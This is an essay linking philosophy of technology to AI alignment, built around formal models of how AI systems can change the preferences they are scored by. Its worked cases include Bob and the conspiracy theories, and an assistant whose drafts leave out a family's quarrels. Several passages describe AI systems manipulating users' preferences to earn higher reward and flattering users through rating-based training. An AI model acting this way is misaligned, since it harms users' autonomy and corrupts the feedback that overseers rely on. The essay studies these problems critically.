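# Mediation theory, script analysis and value sensitive design as tools for AI alignment

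## The problem and the three traditions

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace the concern back to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. An alignment team has to choose an alignment target (the preferences, values or principles the system should serve) and then get the system to serve it. Philosophers and sociologists of technology have studied for decades how the things people make change the people who use them. Three of their traditions bear on alignment: postphenomenology, actor-network theory and value sensitive design.

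The three traditions bear on AI alignment because people live with an AI system after its release. Someone who consults an assistant every day about work, money and family may come to want different things, care less about something, or mean something different by a word such as privacy. Each of these is a value change. Suppose the developer then asks such people whether the assistant serves them well, and they say yes. The assistant may have served the values they already had, or it may have moved their values towards whatever it was doing anyway. The developer cannot tell which from approval alone. If the developer trains the next version on that approval, the effects of the old version become part of the standard for the new one.

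David Collingridge described a general form of this difficulty in 1980: society can steer a technology while it is young but does not yet know its effects, and by the time it knows them, the technology is too entrenched to steer. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek have proposed a moral version of the dilemma: by the time people know what a technology does to society, it may already have changed the values by which they judge it (discussed in John Danaher, *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2021). Van de Poel (2020) similarly argues in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that society's values evolve with its technology and so offer no "normative rock bottom" for guiding it.

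These are conceptual arguments, and the size of the effect is open to dispute. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher doubts that any technology has yet transformed morality outright. He notes that many people now treat internet access as almost a human right, but that people valued communication before the internet existed. For alignment, though, a much smaller change is enough to cause trouble, because any shift in what a person likes affects their ratings.

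### How an assistant gets its alignment target

Today's AI assistants start as language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. Such a program will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one. Developers then train and instruct it to behave as they want, usually with several methods at once.

Much of this training uses human ratings. Hired raters compare two answers to the same request, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgements and uses its predictions as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The assistant learns to maximise this score. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this technique reward modelling. Developers also write down principles, for instance that the assistant should be honest or protect people's privacy, and have a model compare the assistant's answers with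 them during training. The company offering the assistant can also set its task and tone through a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. The company can rewrite this prompt in an afternoon without retraining anything.

Value change can enter through all of these routes. Ratings are the most exposed, since the person who rates an answer today may have spent years using earlier assistants. The effect of a written principle can also change while its wording stays the same, because people have to apply it. If users and staff come to expect less privacy, the same sentence sets a lower standard. When a company revises its system prompt in response to customer feedback, the same influence enters more slowly. Gabriel and Ghazavi warn that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical", so a system could follow them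 faithfully and still do harm. The system may also have helped shape the instructions, intentions and preferences it follows.

### Neither neutral tools nor fate

The problem would hardly exist if technology were a neutral instrument. Most philosophers of technology reject that view because an artefact suits some goals and makes others hard to reach. The neutrality thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* presents it, holds that users can put a technology to good or bad use and that the technology itself favours neither. On this view, an assistant carries out its users' wishes, and any later change in those wishes comes from the users. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis by arguing that artefacts are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value.

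Pitt and his opponents are partly addressing different questions, since he is concerned with where values reside and they are concerned with what artefacts do. Gabriel and Ghazavi avoid the first question. They argue that, wherever values reside, any large-scale technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and in that sense is not neutral. The problem of value change requires only this weaker premise, applied to what people come to want.

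All three traditions also avoid the opposite view, technological determinism. In van de Poel's summary, determinists believe that technology develops by its own laws, largely beyond human choice, and that it fixes the course of society. He finds this view in the work of Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, and in everyday remarks that progress is inevitable. In *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, Bijker and Law (1992) argue against it using the example of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, California, part of which collapsed in the 1989 earthquake. Engineers had known and worried that its concrete pillars lacked spiral reinforcement, but the authorities put off strengthening the road because they lacked money, and that shortage resulted from political decisions about priorities and taxation. Different decisions might have led to a stronger road. A team that builds an assistant makes similar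 choices about whom to ask for ratings and what to reward, and it can revisit them.

### What each tradition asked and claimed

Postphenomenology began with the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. It takes its name from phenomenology, an older school that analyses how human beings relate to the world they live in. Heidegger had observed that a person hammering in a nail attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Ihde concluded that such unnoticed tools alter the person's experience, making some things easier to perceive and others harder.

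Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, took this idea into ethics. He uses the term technological mediation for the way a technology in use helps to shape how people perceive the world and act in it. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of the nape of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who look at the image therefore see the fetus in terms of health and disease, and where abortion is available they also have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The scan thus helps to constitute the child as a possible patient and the parents as people who choose. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek concludes that technologies help to constitute moral subjects. For alignment, this is the most unsettling claim in any of the three traditions, because it implies that users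 have no finished values, independent of the system, by which to judge it. However, Verbeek reaches the claim by interpreting a practice, which does not establish how many parents think differently after a scan.

Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, two French sociologists, came to a related conclusion by studying behaviour. Both worked in actor-network theory, which explains action by networks of people and things and describes both in the same vocabulary. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) asks what makes people behave properly, since the social ties and moral rules that sociologists can find seem too weak to do it. He answers that people have handed part of the work to artefacts. He describes trying to drive without a seat belt and giving in after twenty seconds of a piercing alarm. He then had his mechanics disconnect the sensor, and engineers responded with a belt that straps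 the driver in when the door closes. By then the driver, the car, the engineers and the police together produce the good behaviour, and it is hard to say which of them is the moral one.

In her chapter of the collection that Bijker and Law edited, Akrich argues that designers imagine users with certain tastes, skills and motives and shape the object to fit. She uses the term "script" for the behaviour that an artefact prescribes to its users. She did not think an analyst could identify the script from the object alone, because users may reject the role it gives them or invent another. When she studied a solar lighting kit, she saw the importance of its non-standard plugs only after she had left Paris and watched people in Africa trying to use it. Her position rules out both determinism and the kind of social constructivism that counts only people as actors and leaves out how objects can limit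 what people do.

Verbeek borrowed the concept of the script for his own account of action, so mediation theory and script analysis overlap. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Latour treats human and technological agency as symmetrical, while Verbeek rejects the full symmetry. This disagreement matters little for a seat belt but more for a machine that pursues goals.

Value sensitive design (VSD) began in computing. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, date its roots to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer systems. Friedman first used the name in 1996, and in 1999 she and Kahn joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory. They wanted to know how designers can account for human values methodically throughout a project. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006), in *Value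 Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, propose a repeated cycle of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. They ask designers to consider both users and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system but never use it, such as the patients whose details are in a hospital's computerised records.

Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's features support some values more readily than others, while how people use it depends on their goals. For example, an office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps keep staff accountable but makes privacy difficult. Friedman and Hendry add that technologies both reflect and affect human values, so value sensitive design allows in principle for a design to change the values it was based on.

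In value sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition creates a problem if using a system changes what people consider important, because a designer who asks them again will collect the changed values. Their claim that certain values, such as privacy, are universal but practised differently across cultures is a partial defence. But even if privacy is a universal value, that does not settle how much of her father's medical history a daughter may type into an assistant.

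### What each side had left out

Alignment researchers have acknowledged part of this work. Gabriel and Ghazavi begin from the connection between technology and value, citing the political theorist Langdon Winner and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar in science and technology studies, which is also Akrich and Latour's field. They point to VSD as an existing approach to bringing values into design. They cite nothing by Ihde, Verbeek, Akrich or Latour, who might have supplied an account of how technologies influence people after release. Gabriel and Ghazavi want AI systems to embody principles that the people affected widely endorse, and they propose finding these principles through inclusive public discussion. They do not address the possibility that the AI systems have partly shaped the views people bring to that discussion.

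The technical methods they survey have a similar gap. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's reward function from their behavior, which assumes that the function is already settled. Most of the discussion they reviewed also concerned one person and one system. Some researchers have since built formal models in which a system can change the preferences it serves.

Philosophers and sociologists of technology mostly studied things that do not adapt. The script that engineers build into a car stays the same until someone rebuilds the car or disconnects a wire. An assistant that learns from ratings, however, can acquire prescriptions that no designer wrote, because users rewarded them. Gabriel and Ghazavi make a related point about evaluation, which is that one can ask whether an AI system is itself disposed to act compassionately, while with a car one can ask only whether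 its designers showed compassion. Van de Poel has a different objection. He groups Ihde, Verbeek and VSD with those who regard technology as a human product open to design, and he suspects that this view overstates how far anyone can steer technology.

### An invented case: Mara and her father

Mara, an invented person, is fifty-four and lives an hour from her father, an eighty-three-year-old widower whose memory is failing. Her brother and sister live abroad and depend on her for news. She starts using an AI assistant for advice about his care and to draft her messages to them. The company behind the assistant trains it partly on user ratings, and Mara tends to give a thumbs-up when a draft spares her an argument.

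At the start she believes she owes her father her own time and that paying for help is second best. She tells her siblings everything, including how tired she is and which decisions she doubts. She thinks her father should decide who knows his diagnosis. A year later she thinks of duty mainly as arranging good care, and she visits less often and feels less guilty about it. Her messages are now calm and accurate but omit the quarrels, and she considers them candid. She pastes her father's medical letters into the assistant without hesitation.

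Her ratings have gone up over the year, and she says the assistant has made her a better daughter and sister. She may be right, but in that time her father has also got worse, she is worn out, and a friend who went through the same thing has given her a lot of advice, so the assistant is one of several possible causes. Her father is an indirect stakeholder because he has never used the assistant, and nobody has asked him about it.

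In the second year, Mara connects the assistant to her email and calendar and lets it act on its own. It is now an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, often without a person present. She gives it the goal of keeping her father safe at home and the family on good terms. The agent answers her siblings, books carers, and chooses which details about her father to send to the care agency. Mara reads a summary on Sunday evenings.

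## Stating the problem formally: whose values count when the system changes them

Suppose the developer of Mara's assistant wants one score for how well it served her over the year. In January, Mara would mark down a message that hides a quarrel from her brother, but by December she would mark it up. The developer could score each month by the values Mara held that month, score the whole year by her December values, or score it by her January values. Each choice would produce a different assistant. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the first full formal statement of this problem. By their account, earlier technical work had mostly either tried to remove every incentive to influence people or assumed an answer that suited one setting. They compared eight answers and worked out how a system would behave under each.

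### A decision process whose judge can change

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states *s* that the world can be in and a set of actions *a* that the system can take. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. This works well for chess, because the program's moves don't change what counts as winning.

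Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they score a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The system's action therefore helps determine both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state of the person who does the scoring. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

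Two selves can score the same step differently, so "the highest total reward" is undefined until someone decides which self's score to use for each step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

Someone who treats θ as one more feature of the world, and writes a single reward function that takes it as an input, still has to decide which θ scores each step. The obvious function uses the present θ to score the present step, which is already one of the disputed answers. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can express an objective once someone has chosen it, provided that the state records the whole history.

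Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. They call the course θ would then take its natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of θ more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences the person.

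"Incentive" here describes the objective and doesn't imply that the system wants or plans anything. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system trained only to act as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happened to shift people's preferences, this objective would count as having an influence incentive. The definition therefore covers the unplanned effects that postphenomenologists study in ultrasound scanners and hammers, too.

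### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The premise is realistic. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Bob's original self and his conspiracy-theorist self score a single step as follows.

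| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob does not want the material even if he later becomes a believer, while changed Bob wants it even if he later recovers. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for original Bob is always to do nothing, and the best policy for changed Bob is always to influence him.

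Under the objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, Bob scores each step by the values he holds at the time. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and every later one scores 100 because the changed Bob does. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction 20, so the system should leave Bob alone. Over three steps, influence totals 100 and inaction 30. Over *n* steps, the totals are 100(n − 2) and 10n. Each further step adds 90 to the advantage of influence, so for any horizon of three or more steps the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

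A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the numbers are right, changed Bob really is very satisfied, and perhaps the system has done him good. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum is meaningful only if scores can be added over time and a point from original Bob counts the same as a point from changed Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. It also doesn't help to say that original Bob should have reported a much larger loss, in proportion to the years ahead, because changed Bob could then raise his own figure in reply, and the two would keep raising their figures indefinitely.

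The numbers in the table do not justify trusting original Bob over the changed Bob, though most readers will still feel that they should. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Diana hates nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with the changed Diana. No formula that uses only the scores and transitions can therefore protect original Bob and also favour nudging Diana.

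### How serving the initial preferences can lock them in

The simplest way to protect Bob is to keep his original preferences as the standard. A developer does something close to this by learning a reward function from a person once and then training a system to maximise it. Since the system cannot gain by changing the person's preferences, one might expect it to leave them alone.

For original Bob it does. But suppose the developer first meets Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The best policy is then to keep showing him the material. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to influence him to want it again, because his preferences at that first meeting are still the standard. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A more everyday example is a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a man who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It will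 then encourage these habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also drive the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it until an AI assistant motivates him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life and scores every step of it at −10. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should still keep him at it indefinitely, because he wanted to be a poet more than he wanted to be happy.

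Updating the standard regularly would help Derek but not Bob. If the assistant replans at each step from Derek's current preferences, it stops pushing him once he dislikes being a poet. The same procedure leaves Bob as he is after his preferences have changed, because each time the developer asks him, he says he wants more conspiracy theories. Mara's developer faces both risks. An assistant held to her January values would keep treating paid help as second best while her father got worse and she wore herself out. One retrained every month would follow her values as they changed, including the changes it had caused.

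### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some taken from existing practice and some their own. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step *t*, θ₀ is the person's initial state, θₜ the state at step *t*, and θₙ the final state. The sums (Σ) run over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Intuition | Failure |
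|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Each self should judge the moments it lives through. | It can pay to turn people into selves that are easier to please, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₙ, t) | People often judge best in hindsight. | Earlier selves have no say, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step. |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The system gains nothing by changing the judge. | It can lock preferences in, or make later selves miserable, as with Derek. |
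| Natural shifts reward | Σ over *t* and θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · r(θ, t) | The standard should develop as the person would have done without the system. | The person cannot improve on that course, and the system still pushes Derek into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the evolution of θ as it is under inaction | Without influence, real-time reward is harmless. | Little beyond inaction may remain, and helpful influence is excluded too. |
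| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone. | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ′, t) for one chosen state θ′ | Some selves are better judges than others. | Someone has to choose θ′, and serving it can still move the person away from it. |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without lowering it for another | No self should be worse off because the system exists. | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. |

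Training on human ratings comes closest to the final-reward objective. A rater scores a reply after reading it, when the reply has had its effect. In Bob's terms, a system that influences him before he rates it gets 100, and one that leaves him alone gets 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter users and agree with them. The match is loose, since training at a company involves many raters and further safeguards. But Mara's thumbs-up has the same structure, because she gives it after the draft has affected her idea of what a candid message looks like.

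Privileged reward is attractive because the self whose values it uses need not exist. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person into such a state to ask them, or infer what they would want in it from the biased feedback that real people give.

### Longer and shorter horizons

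Bob's case suggests that the trouble comes from planning ahead, and for real-time reward Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this. The theorem concerns a person with two possible cognitive states, in a finite world without chance, where the system can move the person from the original state to the other but not back. Work out the highest average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run while leaving the person unchanged. If it could earn a higher long-run average after changing the person, then with a long enough horizon every best policy changes them. The reasoning is the same as for Bob. It takes a limited number of steps to change the person, so the cost is limited too, while the gain grows with every step that follows. (Bob himself falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers when the system does nothing.)

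The condition is weak, since it is met whenever at least one reachable self is even slightly easier to please in the long run than the present one.

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives. A system trained over five steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten, and a short horizon may end before a change in the user makes up for the reward lost in producing it. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

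Influence can even be worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps and earns 9 on the third, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others. A real product offers many kinds of influence at once, each with its own pattern of rewards over time. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the system enough time to make users addicted.

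### When every self has to approve

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without deciding which influence is legitimate. They do not want to forbid all influence, since people use therapy chatbots and AI tutors in order to change. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reachable self rates it at least as high as inaction. Among those policies, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy would be better for one self and worse for none.

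Inaction always qualifies, because a policy only has to be no worse than inaction by the values of each possible self. In Bob's case, no other policy does. Any policy that sometimes shows him conspiracy theories replaces a 10 with a −100 by original Bob's values, so original Bob vetoes it. Changed Bob hates inaction but cannot veto it, because inaction is the baseline. Since each possible self can veto a departure from inaction, the system has fewer permitted policies the more those selves disagree.

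ParetoUD selects inaction in four of the five worked examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate. In the other, a man drinks too little water, and all his possible selves accept a system that makes him somewhat more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. Carroll and colleagues reasonably mark this result as hard to assess, since people disagree about frightening someone for his own good even when it works.

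They conclude that a developer must either accept a system that does very little or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They take some comfort in people helping one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Someone in the company still has to decide, and the choice of an objective can hide that decision.

### Formal proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP but reject ParetoUD because they expect it to recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. Their model divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity, and values. It also separates beliefs from preferences, and what the AI does from the design of the interaction, such as how the product frames options or asks for feedback.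 The system improves the person's estimated well-being within several constraints.

One of these constraints is an influence budget. At every step, the developer compares the person's expected preferences with what they would be under a baseline policy. No gap may exceed a set maximum, and the gaps together must stay within the budget. Another forbids the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that a person's preferences are based on.

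This second rule separates Bob from Diana, which no formula over Bob's scores could do. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise gives Diana none. The rule would not settle Mara's case, because she could feel less guilty about visiting less often without having acquired any false beliefs.

Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back at the end, should not reject the path they took. This has the same weakness as final reward, since changed Bob looks back with approval. The influence budget compares average preferences, so a policy with equal chances of pushing a person hard in one direction or the opposite one could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. Carroll and colleagues compare whole probability distributions, which would detect the influence. Kanwal and Tran present their framework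 as a sketch and leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. Until someone specifies these, a developer cannot use the framework to judge whether Mara's assistant went too far.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, move from one user to a population. Each simulated person has values V, represented as a point in a space with fixed dimensions, and a personal assistant with a stored model M of those values. At each step the assistant updates its model by a fraction λ of the gap between the two:

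M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

M averages over the past, so it lags behind V. The assistant pulls its user back towards M with strength α. The user's friends and circumstances also pull on the user. The model assumes that a set of values E fits those circumstances best. People move towards E at a rate *w* as they learn from experience, and E itself drifts.

We can calculate the effect of this backward pull from the equations. If we ignore random variation and assume that all users move together while circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, people's values trail their circumstances by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With invented figures of w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the lag is 10v without assistants and 30v with assistants that pull at a strength of α = 0.1. If the assistants update ten times faster, the lag falls to 12v. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly warn that static alignment risks value lock-in,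 and they favour assistants that adapt.

No assistant in this model gains anything by changing its user. Bob's system influenced him because doing so raised its score, but here lock-in happens because the assistant faithfully serves an out-of-date picture of its user. The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use an assistant more the better it matches their current values, so a person can stay satisfied with an assistant while both drift away from reality together. Mara's rising ratings would look the same whether or not she was in such a trap.

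The lock-in arises partly because Tomašev and colleagues define the assistant's influence as a pull towards the past. A real assistant may instead pull its users towards what its raters liked or its developer's house style. Tomašev and colleagues also make no ethical claim for E, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. The term comes from research on performative prediction, where a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts. Großmann suggests, for example, that everyday contact with AI systems may make people more willing to accept AI agency. The term usefully distinguishes this problem from two others that also make an alignment target uncertain: people disagree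 about what the target should be, and developers find it hard to discover what people want.

Großmann also argues that evaluators should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Otherwise almost any bad outcome can count as misalignment in hindsight. This is a sound rule for evaluation, and it would stop a developer from citing approval in December as proof of good service in January. But using it for training would amount to the initial-reward objective, with its risk of lock-in. A developer could set a new target every year, but each would come from people the previous system had already influenced.

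Other researchers have discussed the two-way relationship without modelling it. For example, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, and set out research questions on the topic in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*.

### What a mediation theorist would question

A mediation theorist would first object to the idea that preferences have a "natural" evolution. In Verbeek's account, technologies help constitute the people who use them, so there is no untouched Mara to use as a comparison. Without the assistant, she would have spent the year with a search engine, a family group chat and the care agency's online forms, and each would also have affected her idea of a good daughter. If her brother uses an assistant to write his replies, AI influences her even when her own assistant does nothing. Carroll and colleagues face a version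 of this problem in their clickbait example, since a recommender always has to recommend something. They count ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The likely reply is that a baseline does not have to be free of other influences. A drug trial needs a control group, but the people in it may be ill and taking other medicines. Carroll and colleagues add that where inaction is especially hard to define, developers should be more cautious about influence. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so one might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's current path includes addiction, discrimination or violence.

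These replies work for the definition of influence, which needs only some comparison, but not for the objectives that give the baseline moral authority. Suppose Mara's alternative was a search engine designed to sell advertisements. Under constrained real-time reward, her assistant would have to leave her with the preferences the search engine would have given her. For ParetoUD, too, the baseline sets the minimum that every self can insist on. Anyone who uses these objectives has to defend the baseline as a good one rather than just call it natural.

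The model also assumes a fixed list of possible selves with known reward functions. Verbeek's example of the ultrasound scan suggests that a technology can create a kind of person nobody had listed, such as a parent who must make decisions about a fetus as a possible patient. Carroll and colleagues can answer that their list includes every state the person could reach, including those reachable only through the AI. They can also point out that a developer who knew the whole list would still have to choose among the selves, and that not knowing it makes this problem worse.

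That defends their negative conclusion well. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to use the model, because the list has to come from somewhere. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning it from many people in different cognitive states, assuming that one person can reach states others already occupy. This could work for a familiar change, such as taking up exercise, but a new technology may lead to states that nobody has reached yet. An incomplete list is a particular problem for ParetoUD, because a single overlooked self might have vetoed the policy it selected.

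The deepest disagreement is about meaning. A DR-MDP represents a change in values as a change in the scores a person gives to steps, while the description of those steps stays the same. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, values move along fixed dimensions. But what Mara means by candour has also changed. In January a candid message to her brother included the quarrels and her doubts. In December she calls a message candid if everything in it is accurate. If the developer asks her in both months how much she values candour, she may give the same high score twice.

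A defender of the formalism can reply that θ covers anything that affects a person's judgement, including how she understands her words. In January Mara would give the message that omits the quarrel a low score, and in December she would give it a high one, so the model represents a change. This is right as long as the description of each step records whether the message mentions the quarrel, which requires someone to know beforehand that this detail matters. Even then, the scores would be the same if Mara still understood candour as she did in January but had come to care less about it. To find out which had changed, the developer would have to show her the message and ask what she thinks her brother has a right to know.

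## Describing how an assistant shapes what its users perceive and do

To find out whether Mara's idea of candour has changed, a developer has to know which details to examine. Her assistant has handled hundreds of messages and a stack of medical letters in a year, and a formal model includes only the details that someone has already written into it. Postphenomenologists find relevant details through what Verbeek calls mediation analysis, in which the analyst describes how one technology changes what people notice and do in one setting.

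### Four relations between people and technologies

The analysis starts from Don Ihde's four kinds of relation between people and technology. In an embodiment relation, people perceive or act through a technology and hardly notice it. In a hermeneutic, or interpretive, relation, they read the technology to learn about something else. In an alterity relation, they interact with it much as they would with another person. In a background relation, it affects their situation while they attend to other things.

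The table shows these relations in Ihde's shorthand, as his followers now write it. The arrow points to what the person attends to. Brackets either group things the person experiences as a unit or mark what has dropped out of attention.

| Relation | Notation | Ordinary example | Mara's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I – technology) → world | Someone looks through a pair of glasses at the street. | Mara dictates a message and thinks only of her brother. |
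| Hermeneutic | I → (technology – world) | Someone reads a thermometer to find out how cold it is outside. | She reads a summary of her father's medical letter. |
| Alterity | I → technology (– world) | Someone negotiates with a cash machine. | She asks whether she is being unfair to her sister. |
| Background | I (– technology – world) | Central heating warms a room while nobody thinks about it. | Stored notes from earlier chats affect the advice she gets today. |

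Verbeek counts only embodiment and hermeneutic relations as mediation, because in these the person perceives or acts on the world through the technology. This restriction makes sense for a cash machine but works poorly for an assistant. When Mara asks about her sister, she treats the assistant as someone to talk to, but she also forms an impression of her sister from its answers.

Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, argues that with language models all four relations overlap and shift within a single activity. He imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet. The stylus works like an extension of the hand, while the person has to read a slider that shows the planting in other seasons. The system suggests a filter for the pond, as a colleague might, and a simulation of the water runs unnoticed. Rost adds a fifth relation, "co-disclosure", because the model writes the slider and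 the other functions while the person draws, so what the computer can do develops during use.

His paper is conceptual and uses invented scenes, so it shows that the relations can overlap but not how often they do. The fifth relation also matters less for Mara, whose assistant mostly writes text. An analyst should still identify the relation separately for each moment of use.

### What a technology brings out and what it encourages

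Verbeek adopts Ihde's idea that a technology that mediates perception always amplifies some aspects of reality and reduces others. An infrared camera pointed at a tree loses most of what the naked eye sees but reveals whether the tree is healthy. Ihde called this way of directing perception "technological intentionality", a term that does not imply that the camera has goals.

To describe how technologies shape action, Verbeek draws on Latour and speaks of invitation and inhibition. Someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up in a household whose members regularly eat instant meals on their own, though nobody intended this. Scripts also concern action rather than perception.

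The paired terms make the analyst look for a loss alongside every gain. This helps a product team, which usually knows the gains already because it worked to produce them.

Both pairs depend on how people use a technology. The telephone and the typewriter began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing or blind. The telephone loosened the tie between where people live and whom they know only because others began using it for ordinary conversation. Ihde calls this variability multistability. Even the intended use can have effects that no designer planned. Revolving doors, for example, are meant to keep out draughts, but people in wheelchairs cannot get through them.

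### The steps, with ultrasound as the example

Verbeek wants designers to carry out a mediation analysis before releasing a product and to use the results in its specifications. He supplies the vocabulary for this analysis but no fixed order of work. Six steps follow fairly naturally from the vocabulary, and his example of the ultrasound scan shows what each step yields.

1. Choose a setting. Here it is a routine scan during pregnancy, in a country where abortion is available. The same machine would have a different role where it is not.
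2. Identify the relation. It is mainly hermeneutic, because the parents and the sonographer look at an image and have to interpret it.
3. List what becomes more and less visible. The risk of Down's syndrome comes into view. The woman's body largely disappears from the picture, along with anything she feels that no image can carry.
4. List what the technology invites and inhibits. The scan invites further tests and a decision, and it makes it harder simply to wait and see.
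5. Ask who the people involved become. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents become answerable for a choice that earlier parents did not face.
6. Vary the use. A couple may want the scan only to find out the due date, or as a first picture for the family album. Another couple may refuse it, but they too have now made a decision, because someone offered them the scan.

Together, the steps lead the analyst from asking whether the scan measures accurately to a moral question that testing its accuracy would not reveal. The sixth step keeps the analyst from assuming that what is true of one use of the machine is true of every use.

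### Mara's messages to her brother

Suppose the analyst chooses the message Mara writes to her brother after a bad visit with her father. He accused her of stealing his bank card, and she shouted at him. She describes this to the assistant in four angry lines and asks for an update she can send.

While Mara types, she is confiding in the assistant, so the relation is one of alterity. Once she adopts the draft, the relation becomes closer to embodiment, since she sends the words as her own and her brother takes them to be hers. The draft emphasizes the new medication, the date of the next appointment and the fact that her father is eating better. It mentions that he was "a little confused about his bank card", but leaves out the accusation, the shouting and her doubt about whether he can go on living alone.

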